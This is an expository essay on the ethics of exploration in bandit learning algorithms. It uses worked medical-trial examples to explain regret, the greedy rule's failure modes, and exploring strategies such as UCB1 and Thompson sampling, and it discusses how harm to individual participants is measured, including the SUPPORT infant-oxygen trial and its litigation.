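# The Ethics of Exploration in Bandit Learning

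## Learning when only the chosen action's outcome is seen

A bandit algorithm repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and, after each one, observes only the result of the action it took. A hospital might use one to choose between two drugs, or a website to choose between two headlines. To find out which action is best, the algorithm has to try actions that look worse than the current favourite. When each decision affects a different person, some people get an option that looked worse for them, while most of the benefit goes to people who come later. The ethics of exploration concerns when that is acceptable and who should be given the options that look worse.

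When a bank turns down a loan applicant, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid the loan. When a court keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. When a doctor gives a patient the standard drug, nobody learns how that patient would have done on a new one. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) uses all three cases to illustrate settings in which an algorithm's decisions determine the data it learns from. The missing result in each case is a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person under an action that the decision-maker did not take.

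Doctors choosing between two drugs can learn from either choice, because they see whether the patient recovers. In lending and bail, only one of the two choices produces a result to learn from. A loan that a bank refuses can't be repaid or defaulted on, so the bank's records show which loans went bad but don't show which applicants it was wrong to refuse.

### The bandit problem

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A player faces several machines that look identical but pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by paying to play. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the phrase "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper, but the problem is older. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that it had so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany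 as a form of sabotage.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the problem. The algorithm has a fixed set of actions, called arms. A total of *T* people arrive one at a time, and *T* is called the horizon. For each person, the algorithm picks one arm and then observes a reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not. Each arm *a* has a mean reward *μ(a)*, which is the probability of success when outcomes are scored 0 or 1. These means don't change, and they are unknown at the start. The aim is to maximize the total reward over all *T* people.

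This simplified model assumes that patients are random draws from an unchanging population and that each result comes in before the next person arrives, whereas a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. A common extension makes the model more realistic by letting the algorithm use information about each person before choosing, such as age, income or test results. Researchers call this information the context. The goal is then to find a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, instead of one good arm for everyone, because a drug that suits younger patients may be wrong for older ones.

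The standard measure of how well an algorithm does is regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always taking the truly best action:

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here *μ\** is the mean reward of the best arm, and *a_t* is the arm that person *t* received. The first term is the expected total reward if everybody had received the best arm. The sum is the expected total reward from the arms that people did receive.

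Suppose a standard treatment works for 50% of people and a new one works for either 60% or 40%, but nobody knows which. An algorithm gives the standard treatment to 300 patients and the new one to 700. If the new treatment's true rate is 60%, giving it to all 1,000 patients would lead to 600 expected recoveries. The actual assignment leads to 0.5 × 300 + 0.6 × 700 = 570, so the regret is 30 recoveries. If the true rate is 40%, the standard treatment is better, and the same assignment has a regret of 70. With contexts, regret is measured against the best arm for people with each patient's characteristics.

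Regret is calculated from each patient's chance of recovery, whatever the actual outcome. A patient who receives the inferior treatment adds 0.1 to the total even if they recover, and a patient who receives the better treatment adds nothing even if they die. Regret also doesn't depend on which patients receive the inferior treatment. The 30 lost recoveries come from 300 people, each of whom had a chance of recovery ten percentage points lower than it could have been. The total would be the same if those people were the first 300 to arrive, 300 members of one ethnic group, or 300 patients chosen at random.

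Researchers mostly care about how regret grows as the horizon lengthens. An algorithm that settles permanently on the inferior treatment adds 0.1 to the total regret with every further patient. An algorithm that learns adds less and less, so the average regret per person shrinks towards zero. Kannan and colleagues use the standard term "no-regret" for such an algorithm. The label can mislead outsiders, because the total regret may still be large, and the patients who received the inferior treatment do not regain the chance of success they lost.

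### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Much of machine learning does not have this difficulty, because the learner sees the correct answer whatever it predicts. A program that learns to read handwritten digits, for example, trains on images that people have already labelled. Similarly, a weather forecaster can see whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

Slivkins classifies decision problems by how much the decision-maker learns after each choice. An investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others performed, which is full feedback. A shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price, but not whether the customer would have paid more. This is partial feedback. A news site that shows a reader one headline learns only whether the reader clicked on that headline, which is bandit feedback. Medical treatment also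 gives bandit feedback.

A larger database cannot by itself supply the missing outcomes, for a reason Holland (1986) explains in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Each person *u* has two potential outcomes, *Y_t(u)* under the treatment and *Y_c(u)* under the control, and the effect of the treatment on that person is the difference between them. Since each person receives only one or the other, nobody can observe both outcomes, and so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year but not the score that the old programme would have produced.

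The usual way round the problem is to give up on the individual and estimate an average:

$$E(Y_t - Y_c) = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

The left-hand side is the average effect over a population, and it involves pairs of outcomes that are never observed together. The right-hand side involves two separate averages, which can be estimated from different people. This is why trials work, but it also means that somebody has to receive each treatment. If every patient gets the control, the estimate of *E(Y_c)* becomes arbitrarily precise with enough patients, while *E(Y_t)* remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

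Suppose doctors think there is a 40% probability that the new treatment works for 60% of patients rather than 40%. They then give another 10,000 patients the standard treatment. The results confirm that the standard treatment works half the time, but the probability for the new one is still 40%. Treating even one patient with the new treatment would change that probability. If the patient recovers, Bayes' rule raises it to (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4), which is 50%. If the patient does not recover, it falls to about 31%.

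Assumptions can partly make up for missing outcomes. A bank might suppose that the applicants it refused would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants with similar incomes. Holland allows that science often proceeds by assuming that one case is like another, but adds that such assumptions are usually untestable. The bank's assumption is especially doubtful because it refused those applicants when something about them looked worse. A modeller may also assume that a single formula governs the rewards of every arm. If that is true, an outcome under one arm gives information about the others. When the arms have little in common, as with two unrelated drugs, the only way to learn about a drug is to try it.

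### Exploration and exploitation

With the probability at 40%, the new treatment has an expected success rate of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, against 50% for the standard. Giving the next patient the standard treatment is exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. Giving that patient the new treatment is exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn from its outcome. Exploring here lowers the patient's chance of success by two percentage points, but it could lead to all later patients receiving a treatment that works for 60%. A greedy rule, which always exploits, would never give the new treatment in this situation and so would produce no further evidence about whether it is better.

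The value of learning depends on how many people are still to be treated. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) describes the two aims as "earn and learn" and uses a trial of four patients to show how they interact. At the start, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each treatment. The first patient receives treatment 1 and recovers. The second also receives it and does not. Both treatments now have an expected success rate of one half, but the best plan gives the third patient treatment 2 because the result will be more informative about how to treat the fourth. The fourth patient then receives whichever treatment has the higher expected success rate, since there are no later patients who could benefit from further learning.

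In that example the third patient gives up nothing, because the two treatments were tied. Often they are not tied, and the best treatment for the current patient differs from the one doctors would learn the most from. For 100 patients and the same starting ignorance, Berry calculates that the best possible strategy succeeds for about 65% of them, compared with 50% if the accumulating results are ignored. Someone who knew both success rates from the outset could expect about 67%.

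### Thompson's concern

The first statement of the problem came from medicine and had a moral purpose. In 1933 William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, objected to collecting many observations before analysing any of them. He saw no reason to ignore data, "however meagre", when somebody had to act before more could arrive. Jacko records that Thompson expected the idea to matter most where data come in slowly or where "the individuals treated are valuable".

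Thompson proposed calculating, from the results so far, the probability that one treatment is better than the other, and assigning patients in that proportion. If the new treatment had a 40% probability of being better, 40% of the next patients would receive it. As evidence builds up, a larger share of patients gets whichever treatment is doing well. Statisticians now call this Thompson sampling and usually describe it as a random draw for each patient. But Don Berry points out in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012) that Thompson wrote of fixing the fraction of patients who get each treatment, and did not present the rule as the best possible one. Thompson hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) quotes as evidence of an explicitly ethical motive.

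If a trial splits 1,000 patients evenly and researchers look at the results only at the end, 500 people receive the inferior treatment, even if the better one is clear halfway through. In the running example, that is a regret of 50 recoveries. Thompson's rule gives fewer patients the inferior treatment than such a trial does. But it does worse by some patients than a doctor who gives each one whatever looks best that day, because it sends 40% of them to the treatment with the lower expected success rate. Kannan and colleagues have this second comparison in mind when they write that exploration means "explicitly sacrificing the well-being of one individual" for the possible benefit of others. Thompson had used the same word, sacrifice, for what happens to patients when a trial fails to adapt. Both uses are fair, and much of the later disagreement depends on which comparison a writer assumes.

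Exploration poses no moral problem for a gambler. The same person loses a coin on an unpromising machine and later collects the winnings from a better one, so exploring is prudent. A website that shows a visitor a dull headline does little harm. But a patient with a serious disease may have only one course of treatment, and a refused borrower or a jailed defendant may not come before the same algorithm again. Exploration can therefore raise the total reward over all *T* people while leaving some of them worse off than they needed to be.

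In March 2018 about fifty researchers and officials met in Philadelphia to review research on fairness in machine learning, most of which had dealt with one-off classification, where the data are simply given. In their report on the meeting, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) listed the need to explore among the causes of unfairness, alongside biased data, and raised two ethical questions about it. The first was when the burdens of exploration fall disproportionately on one part of the population, which a single figure for regret doesn't show. The second was how much learning would slow if people considered it immoral, in medicine for instance, ever to give a patient a treatment believed to be inferior, and whether the slower learning would itself cause unfairness.

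## Why always choosing the best-looking action can fail

A hospital that never gives a patient a treatment its doctors believe to be inferior is following the greedy rule. No patient accepts a worse prospect for anyone else's sake. But the hospital may settle on the treatment that is actually worse and give it to every later patient, either because it never tries the better one or because it gives up on it too soon.

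### A treatment that nobody tries

In the earlier example, doctors know that the standard treatment works for 50% of people. They think the new one has a 40% chance of working for 60% of people and a 60% chance of working for 40%. Its expected success rate is 48%, so the greedy rule never tries it, and after ten thousand patients the doctors know no more about it than they did at the start.

If the new treatment is better, the greedy rule will always miss it, with or without bad luck. The doctors estimate a 40% chance that it is better. Missing it would mean 1,000 fewer recoveries among 10,000 people, so the expected loss is 400 recoveries.

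A short trial would avoid most of that loss. Say the doctors give the new treatment to the first 100 patients and adopt it only if more than half of them recover. By the doctors' estimate, this means two fewer recoveries among those 100 patients. After the trial, the doctors choose the right treatment about 97% of the time if the new one works for 60%, and about 98% of the time if it works for 40%. Over all 10,000 people, they can expect roughly 370 more recoveries than under the greedy rule.

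The example is extreme in that the doctors know the standard treatment's rate exactly. If they were unsure of it, a run of poor results might push its estimate below 48% and lead the greedy rule to try the new treatment. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how often this can happen. The proof assumes that the decision-maker's starting beliefs are accurate, meaning that the true rates are drawn from those beliefs. The probability that the greedy rule never tries the arm with the lower expected rate is then at least the difference between the two expected rates. If one treatment starts at 70% and the other at 40%, there is at least a 30% chance that the greedy rule never tries the second.

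To prove this, let *Z* be the current estimate of the favourite's advantage. New results move *Z* up or down, but the average change is zero, because a decision-maker who expected the estimate to fall would already have lowered it. The greedy rule tries the other arm only when *Z* falls to zero or below. If that always happened eventually, the average of *Z* at that moment would be zero or less, when it should equal the starting advantage. So there must be some probability that *Z* never falls to zero. Since *Z* can't be larger than 1, that probability is at least as large as the starting advantage.

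With expected rates of 50% and 48%, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of failure is at least 2%, whatever the shape of the beliefs. In the example, the actual chance of never trying the new treatment is 100%.

### A treatment dropped too soon

Trying the new treatment isn't enough if the greedy rule can stop trying it. Suppose now that the new treatment truly works for 60% of people, and that the doctors start with no idea of its rate, treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They still know that the standard treatment works for 50%. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected rate of the new treatment is

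$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The new treatment's expected success rate is at least 50% as long as it has had at least as many successes as failures. The two treatments start out tied, and ties go to the new one, so the greedy rule keeps giving the new treatment until failures first outnumber successes. Its expected rate then falls below 50%, the rule switches to the standard treatment, and no further result can change the comparison.

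To find the chance of this, keep track of successes minus failures, which starts at 0, rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. Let *q* be the probability that it ever reaches −1. With probability 0.4 this happens on the first patient. With probability 0.6 the count rises to 1 instead, and it must then fall by one step twice, each time with probability *q*. So

$$q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2$$

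The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The treatment succeeds more often than it fails, so the count tends to climb and has some chance of never reaching −1. That means *q* is less than 1, so it must be 2/3, which equals 0.4/0.6.

The greedy rule abandons the better treatment two times out of three. In more than half of all runs, it does so by the fifth patient. For 10,000 people, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.1 × 2/3, or about 667 recoveries. The few patients who get the new treatment before the switch change this figure by less than one.

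The opposite mistake does little harm. If the new treatment really worked for only 40% of patients, the greedy rule would still begin with it, but would drop it after five patients on average, losing half a recovery. The rule keeps giving a treatment it overrates, so the results correct the estimate, but it stops giving one it underrates and gets no more results to correct that estimate.

Collecting more data at the start helps a lot. If the doctors give the new treatment to 100 patients regardless of the early results, and only then follow the greedy rule, the chance of wrongly abandoning it falls from 67% to about 3.5%. But a hospital that treats enough people will still lose more from that 3.5% chance than from any other part of the process.

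### How general the problem is

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a classic example. Suppose a learner tries each arm once, and the best arm fails while another succeeds. The best arm now has an average of 0. The other arm's average can never fall to 0, because it has had one success, so a rule that always picks the highest average never returns to the best arm. With two arms whose true success rates are 60% and 50%, this happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time.

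Banihashem and colleagues show that such accidents can matter even when the greedy rule starts with more than one or two results per arm. When the two arms are close enough that *N* early results on each can't reliably separate them, the chance that the rule never again chooses the better one is at least proportional to 1/√*N*. Four times as much early data only halves that minimum. The probability that every early patient on the better treatment fails shrinks much faster, falling exponentially as results accumulate. For arms that are further apart, the guaranteed minimum chance of never choosing the better one again also falls exponentially.

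No fixed amount of preliminary testing solves the problem in every case. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, for any number of initial trials per arm chosen in advance, there are success rates for which the greedy rule's expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of people.

Whether the greedy rule can get stuck in a particular problem depends on what the decision-maker can infer about one arm from another. Slivkins and colleagues answer this question for problems with a finite list of possible reward patterns. They define a "decoy" as an alternative set of success rates under which the best arm is one that is actually inferior, and that arm's success rate is the same as its true rate. In the first example, suppose the new treatment actually works for 60% of patients. The possibility that it works for only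 40% is a decoy, because the standard treatment would then be best and would still work for 50%. A hospital that gives only the standard treatment will see the same results either way.

If a decoy exists and the greedy rule starts with one result from each arm, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy arm forever. If none exists, its average regret per person shrinks to zero. This happens, for example, when doctors know that two treatments' success rates add up to 110%, because finding that one works for 50% of patients reveals that the other works for 60%. Almost any sensible algorithm succeeds in such cases, so they don't show that the greedy rule has any special merit. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that, without information about each person, the greedy rule fails in most of the reward structures that researchers study. With that information, it can succeed or fail, and it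 may do well if people vary enough for its ordinary choices to supply the missing comparisons.

These theorems show that the greedy rule has some positive probability of failing, which may be small. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the rule misses the best arm at least 1% of the time, but has no regret after the first trials 81% of the time. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, note that the rule tends to work well in many applications despite its poor worst-case performance.

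The loss depends on how long the mistake lasts. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that, when outcomes are successes or failures, the greedy rule almost surely settles on one arm for good. Its regret is then roughly the number of people, times the difference between the best arm and the one it settles on, times the probability of settling there, plus a limited loss from before it settles. The figure of 667 recoveries is an example of this formula. The same calculation gives a loss of about 6 for 100 people and nearly 67,000 for a million.

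Customers can collectively follow a greedy rule without anyone programming it. Each reads earlier reviews and buys whatever looks best, since none has a reason to try an unpromising product for the benefit of later customers. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, find that expected regret typically still grows in proportion to the number of people even when each person makes several decisions and so gains something from experimenting. This holds however many decisions each person makes, as long as the number is fixed.

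### Three rules that explore

The simplest remedy is to override the greedy rule now and then. A rule called epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random, regardless of the estimates, with some small probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest estimate. If ε is 10% and there are two treatments, half of the random picks are the treatment with the lower estimate, so 5% of patients get it.

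The random picks continue whatever the results, so an underrated treatment always gets tried again. But an epsilon-greedy rule with a fixed ε also keeps giving 5% of patients the inferior treatment long after the evidence is clear. If the recovery rates are 60% and 50%, about 50 fewer people in every 10,000 recover, for as long as the rule runs. Designers can reduce this loss by lowering ε over time. Slivkins analyses a schedule in which ε falls roughly as one over the cube root of the number of people so far, which would mean about 10% at the thousandth patient and 5% at the ten-thousandth. The regret per person then shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than under rules that adjust their exploration to the results.

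Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules make that adjustment by being optimistic about arms they know little about. The best-known version, UCB1, gives each arm *a* the score

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n(a)}}$$

Here *μ̄(a)* is the arm's average result so far, *n(a)* is the number of people who have received it, and *T* is the horizon. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as results for that arm come in. UCB1 always picks the arm with the highest score.

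Suppose the horizon is 10,000 and the new treatment has worked for 45 of the first 100 people to receive it. UCB1 adds a bonus of about 0.43 to that success rate, giving the new treatment a score of 0.88. The standard treatment has a known success rate of 50%, so it gets no bonus and scores 0.50. UCB1 therefore gives the next patient the new treatment, even though its average result so far is worse. The rule always picks the treatment with the highest score, but the score reflects how good a treatment might be, so a patient who wanted the best expected result would choose the standard treatment.

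Thompson sampling achieves a similar result through randomness. For each patient, it draws a success rate for every arm from that arm's current probability distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being picked therefore matches its probability of being the best. In the first example, once the new treatment has ten more failures than successes, the probability that it works for 60% of patients is about 1.1%, so only about one patient in ninety would get it.

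In the first example, the next patient has a 5% chance of receiving the new treatment under epsilon-greedy with ε at 10%, and a 40% chance under Thompson sampling. An optimistic rule that scored the new treatment by its better possible success rate, 60%, would be certain to choose it. All three rules therefore give some patients a treatment with a lower expected success rate, but they differ in how many patients this affects and how quickly it stops.

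Banihashem and colleagues study optimistic decision-makers, who add a bonus of the same general form as UCB1's but with a constant in place of the term that grows with the horizon. A larger constant makes permanent failure exponentially less likely, but for any fixed constant some chance of it remains, and regret still grows in proportion to the number of people. UCB1 avoids this because its bonus increases with ln *T*. They also find that if a modest fraction of decision-makers are sufficiently optimistic, their choices produce enough evidence to correct the others.

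### The least exploration a reliable learner can do

All the successful rules give some people the inferior arm, and in 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that even a cleverer rule can reduce that number only to a certain point. Their result applies to rules that are consistently good, meaning that whatever the true success rates are, the expected number of people who receive an inferior arm grows more slowly than any positive power of *T*. Without some such condition, no bound is possible. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that always plays arm 1, which has no regret whenever arm 1 is best.

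For outcomes scored 0 or 1, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the bound as

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{E[R(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\mu(a) < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu(a)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu(a), \mu^*)}$$

where

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\bigl(\ln p - \ln q\bigr) + (1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl(*p*, *q*), measures how much evidence each result provides, on average, that the true rate is *p* rather than *q*. It is small when the two rates are close, because the results then look much alike. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states the bound, a consistently good learner must try each inferior arm on at least about ln *T* / kl people.

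Take the case in which the new treatment works for 40%, the standard one works for 50%, and the new one could have had any rate. Then kl(0.4, 0.5) is about 0.02014, and for 10,000 people

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.02014} \approx 457$$

So about 457 people receive the inferior treatment, and about 46 fewer people recover as a result. The logarithm reflects how strong the evidence must be before the learner drops a treatment. If the new treatment worked for slightly more than 50% of patients, the chance of seeing a recovery rate of 40% or lower among *n* patients would be roughly *e* to the power −0.02014*n*. Dropping the treatment for good by mistake would affect everyone who remains, so that chance must fall to about one in 10,000, which takes 457 patients. For a million people, a population a hundred times as large, the figure is 686, only about 50% more.

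The bound depends heavily on which rates the new treatment could have. *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* (2023) gives a general form of the bound, based on the alternative that is hardest to rule out among those that would make the arm at least as good as the best. If the new treatment could have any rate, that alternative is 50%. If the rate could only be 40% or 60%, as in the first example, the alternative is 60%, which is much easier to distinguish from 40%, so the number of people falls from 457 to about 114.

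These figures are illustrative, because the theorem applies as the horizon grows without limit. For a new treatment that works for 49%, the same formula gives about 46,000 people, which is impossible when only 10,000 will ever arrive. Practical rules may also use more people than the minimum. With the bonus given above, UCB1 would give roughly 1,840 people a treatment that works for 40% before abandoning it, about four times the bound. Slivkins reports that a version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to the bound as the horizon grows.

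Over a limited horizon, a learner can also do well with less exploration than the bound suggests if it accepts a small chance of settling permanently on a worse arm. Zhou and colleagues study greedy rules that add imaginary results to each arm's record. Suppose the doctors credit the new treatment with ten imaginary successes. They will then abandon it only when real failures exceed real successes by 11. If the treatment works for 60% of patients, the chance that they ever abandon it is (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2%, and the expected loss over 10,000 people falls from 667 recoveries to about 12. If it works for 40%, they drop it after about 55 patients on average and lose 5 or 6 recoveries. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, such rules matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading algorithms when the imaginary results were carefully chosen.

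A padded rule still explores, since it gives patients the new treatment while the real results favour the standard one. It also isn't consistently good in Lai and Robbins's sense, because the 1.2% chance of error never goes away. Over a million people, more than 1,100 fewer people would recover as a result. Whether that risk is sensible depends on how many people the hospital expects to treat.

Meeting the Lai–Robbins bound does not make a learner safe either, because the bound concerns average regret. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that algorithms designed to reach the bound necessarily have a very heavy-tailed regret distribution. These algorithms have low regret on average but very high regret in a few runs.

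## What exploration costs the person it is tried on

An algorithm may assign a patient a treatment in order to gather data on it. How much the patient loses depends on whether that treatment is compared with the one that looked best at the time, the one that was truly best, or whatever the patient would have received without the algorithm.

### Three measures of the loss

As in the formula for regret, *μ(a)* is an arm's true mean reward and *a_t* is the arm that person *t* received. Write *m_t(a)* for the expected reward of arm *a* on the evidence available when that person arrives, and *d_t* for the arm that the person would have received without the algorithm. The three losses are

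$$\begin{aligned} \text{against the action that looked best:} \quad & \max_a m_t(a) - m_t(a_t) \\ \text{against the truly best action:} \quad & \mu^* - \mu(a_t) \\ \text{against having no algorithm:} \quad & \mu(d_t) - \mu(a_t) \end{aligned}$$

In the running example, the standard treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one has a 40% chance of being better. For a patient who receives the new treatment, the results in percentage points are:

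| Compared with | If the new treatment works for 60% | If it works for 40% | On the doctors' present beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment that looked best | loss of 2 | loss of 2 | loss of 2 |
| The truly best treatment | no loss | loss of 10 | loss of 6 |
| No algorithm, standard treatment | gain of 10 | loss of 10 | loss of 2 |
| No algorithm, an older drug that works for 30% | gain of 30 | gain of 10 | gain of 18 |

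On the evidence the doctors had when they made the decision, the patient's chance of success was 48% instead of 50%, and nothing they discover later changes that. But if the new treatment actually works for 60% of patients, this patient had a 60% chance all along, and the patients on the supposedly safer standard treatment each lost 10 percentage points. Regret is the sum of losses relative to the action that is actually best, so it includes those patients' losses but not the 2 points this patient gave up on the evidence available at the time.

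Given the doctors' beliefs, a patient on the standard treatment can expect to fall 4 points short of the best treatment, because there is a 40% chance that the new treatment is 10 points better. A patient on the new treatment can expect to fall 6 points short. Exploration accounts for only the 2-point difference. The other 4 points come from not knowing which treatment is better, and affect both patients.

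Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, distinguish the action that currently looks best from the default, which is what a person would choose without the system and without knowing how earlier users fared. The two can differ as an algorithm learns. Suppose it has established that a new treatment works for 60% of patients, while doctors elsewhere still prescribe the standard one, which works for 50%. It then tries a third treatment with an expected success rate of 55%. The patient who receives it is 5 percentage points worse off than with the new treatment but 5 points better off than with the standard one. Early users don't have this advantage over the default, and Bahar and colleagues point out that some of them could do better by not using the system.

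### The same comparisons in real trials

Most drug trials fix the split between treatments in advance, but the same three comparisons apply to each participant. The 40% chance in the running example is realistic for cancer research. According to *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, a review of 743 US National Cancer Institute trials found that researchers favoured the new treatment in 41% of comparisons.

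In more recent cancer trials, patients on new drugs lived slightly longer on average. Iskander, Moyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits and Risks of Receiving Investigational Solid Tumor Drugs*, pooled 128 trials with 47,050 patients and found that the new drugs added 1.18 months of survival but raised the risk of a serious adverse event by about 7 percentage points, from about 30%. An algorithm that scored only survival would not account for these adverse events.

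Comparisons with ordinary care are harder to interpret, because people who join trials tend to differ from people who don't. Pooling all the available studies, *Survival Benefit Associated With Participation in Clinical Trials of Anticancer Drugs* (2024) finds that the death rate was about 24% lower among participants than among patients in routine care. In the high-quality studies it was 9% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

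Random assignment does not seem to do much harm either. *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* reports no significant difference in the main outcomes in 23 of 25 trials that compared random assignment with treatment chosen by doctors or patients. But a 2-point loss like the one in the running example would be easy to miss, because researchers would need nearly 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

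The choice of comparison was central to a public dispute over SUPPORT, an American trial that randomly assigned about 1,300 extremely premature infants to a lower or a higher range of blood oxygen. Before discharge, 19.9% of the lower-range group died, compared with 16.2% of the higher-range group and 24.1% of infants who were not in the trial. The lower-range group's death rate was therefore 3.7 percentage points higher than the other group's but 4.2 points lower than that of infants outside the trial.

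In *SUPPORTing Premature Infants*, Lantos compares participants with infants outside the trial and argues that participants were safer. But the mothers in the two groups differed in background and in their care before the birth. Once researchers adjusted for such factors, enrolment made no significant difference to the risk of death.

In *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016) instead asked what care the infants would have received without the trial. Two of these researchers worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had criticised the trial. Their review covered more than 100 hospitals. Except in one older study, the target range in ordinary care always extended to at least 92%. The trial's lower range stopped at 89%, while its higher range matched ordinary care. If this is right, the higher-range group better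 shows what would have happened to the lower-range infants without the trial, and by that comparison the trial raised their risk.

### Why nobody can prove that one person was harmed

Suppose the new treatment turns out to work for only 40% of patients, and one of the people who received it did not recover. That person might not have recovered on the standard treatment either. Proving harm would require knowing what would have happened on the standard treatment, which nobody observed.

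A larger trial does not help because, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it does not reveal which outcome under one treatment belongs to the same person as which outcome under the other. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what the recovery rates from a trial do imply. Let *p₀* be the recovery rate on the standard treatment and *p₁* the rate on the new one. The share of people *H* who would recover on the standard treatment but not on the new one satisfies

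$$\max(p_0 - p_1,\ 0) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1)$$

If the new treatment works for 40%, *H* is between 10% and 50%. Out of every 100 people who receive it, 60 do not recover, and between 10 and 50 of those would have recovered on the standard treatment. The chance that the new treatment harmed this patient is therefore between 17% and 83%.

If the new treatment works for 60% of patients, *H*, the share it harms, could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, even though the treatment is better on average. Information about patients, such as their age, can narrow this range. But Kallus proves that it determines *H* exactly only if, within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the treatments has the same outcome for everyone.

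The families of three infants in the SUPPORT trial faced this problem in court. Two of the infants, both in the lower-range group, developed neurological problems. The third, in the higher-range group, developed an eye disease but had no permanent vision loss. The families' expert testified that the trial had increased the infants' risks.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, in *Looney et al v. Moore et al* (2015), ruled against the families because they had not shown that the trial had "probably caused" the injuries, which extreme prematurity could have caused anyway. The families also argued that the added risk was itself an injury, as if a doctor had played "Russian roulette" with a newborn who happened to survive. The court rejected this too, because the harm had never occurred. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the 11th Circuit upheld the decision in *Looney v.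 Moore* (2018).

Despite the rulings, the trial may have harmed some infants. If the death rates in the two groups were exact, Kallus's formula would imply that at least 19% of the infants who died on the lower range, and possibly all of them, would have survived on the higher one. But no family could find out whether its own child was among them.

One legal response to missing proof is the "lost chance" doctrine, which bases compensation on how much the malpractice reduced a patient's chance of cure (Stein, *Understanding “Lost Chances to Recover” (and Looney v. Moore)*). Stein puts that reduction at zero for these infants, because their parents faced a choice between two roughly equal dangers. In the running example, the same method would give a loss of 2 points on the evidence available at the time.

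Statisticians disagree about whether prospects capture everything that matters. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives an example of two treatments with the same average effect. One harms nobody, while the other kills 10% of patients who would have recovered untreated. Judging the treatments by average prospects would hide that difference.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, reply that counting the people who do worse can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment. They prefer to compare expected utilities, which reflect how good or bad each outcome is and can't produce a circle. Expected utilities are also more practical for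 a hospital deciding whether to explore, because a trial can estimate them.

### Who pays in each setting

An algorithm's reward may measure the interests of someone other than the person it decides about. In a drug trial, the reward is the patient's recovery, so the patient loses out if the treatment is worse. A lender's reward is profit. When it explores by lending to an applicant it would otherwise refuse, it risks its money and the applicant gets the loan they asked for. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the lender's dilemma as choosing between using clients to improve its risk estimates and treating them according to its current estimates.

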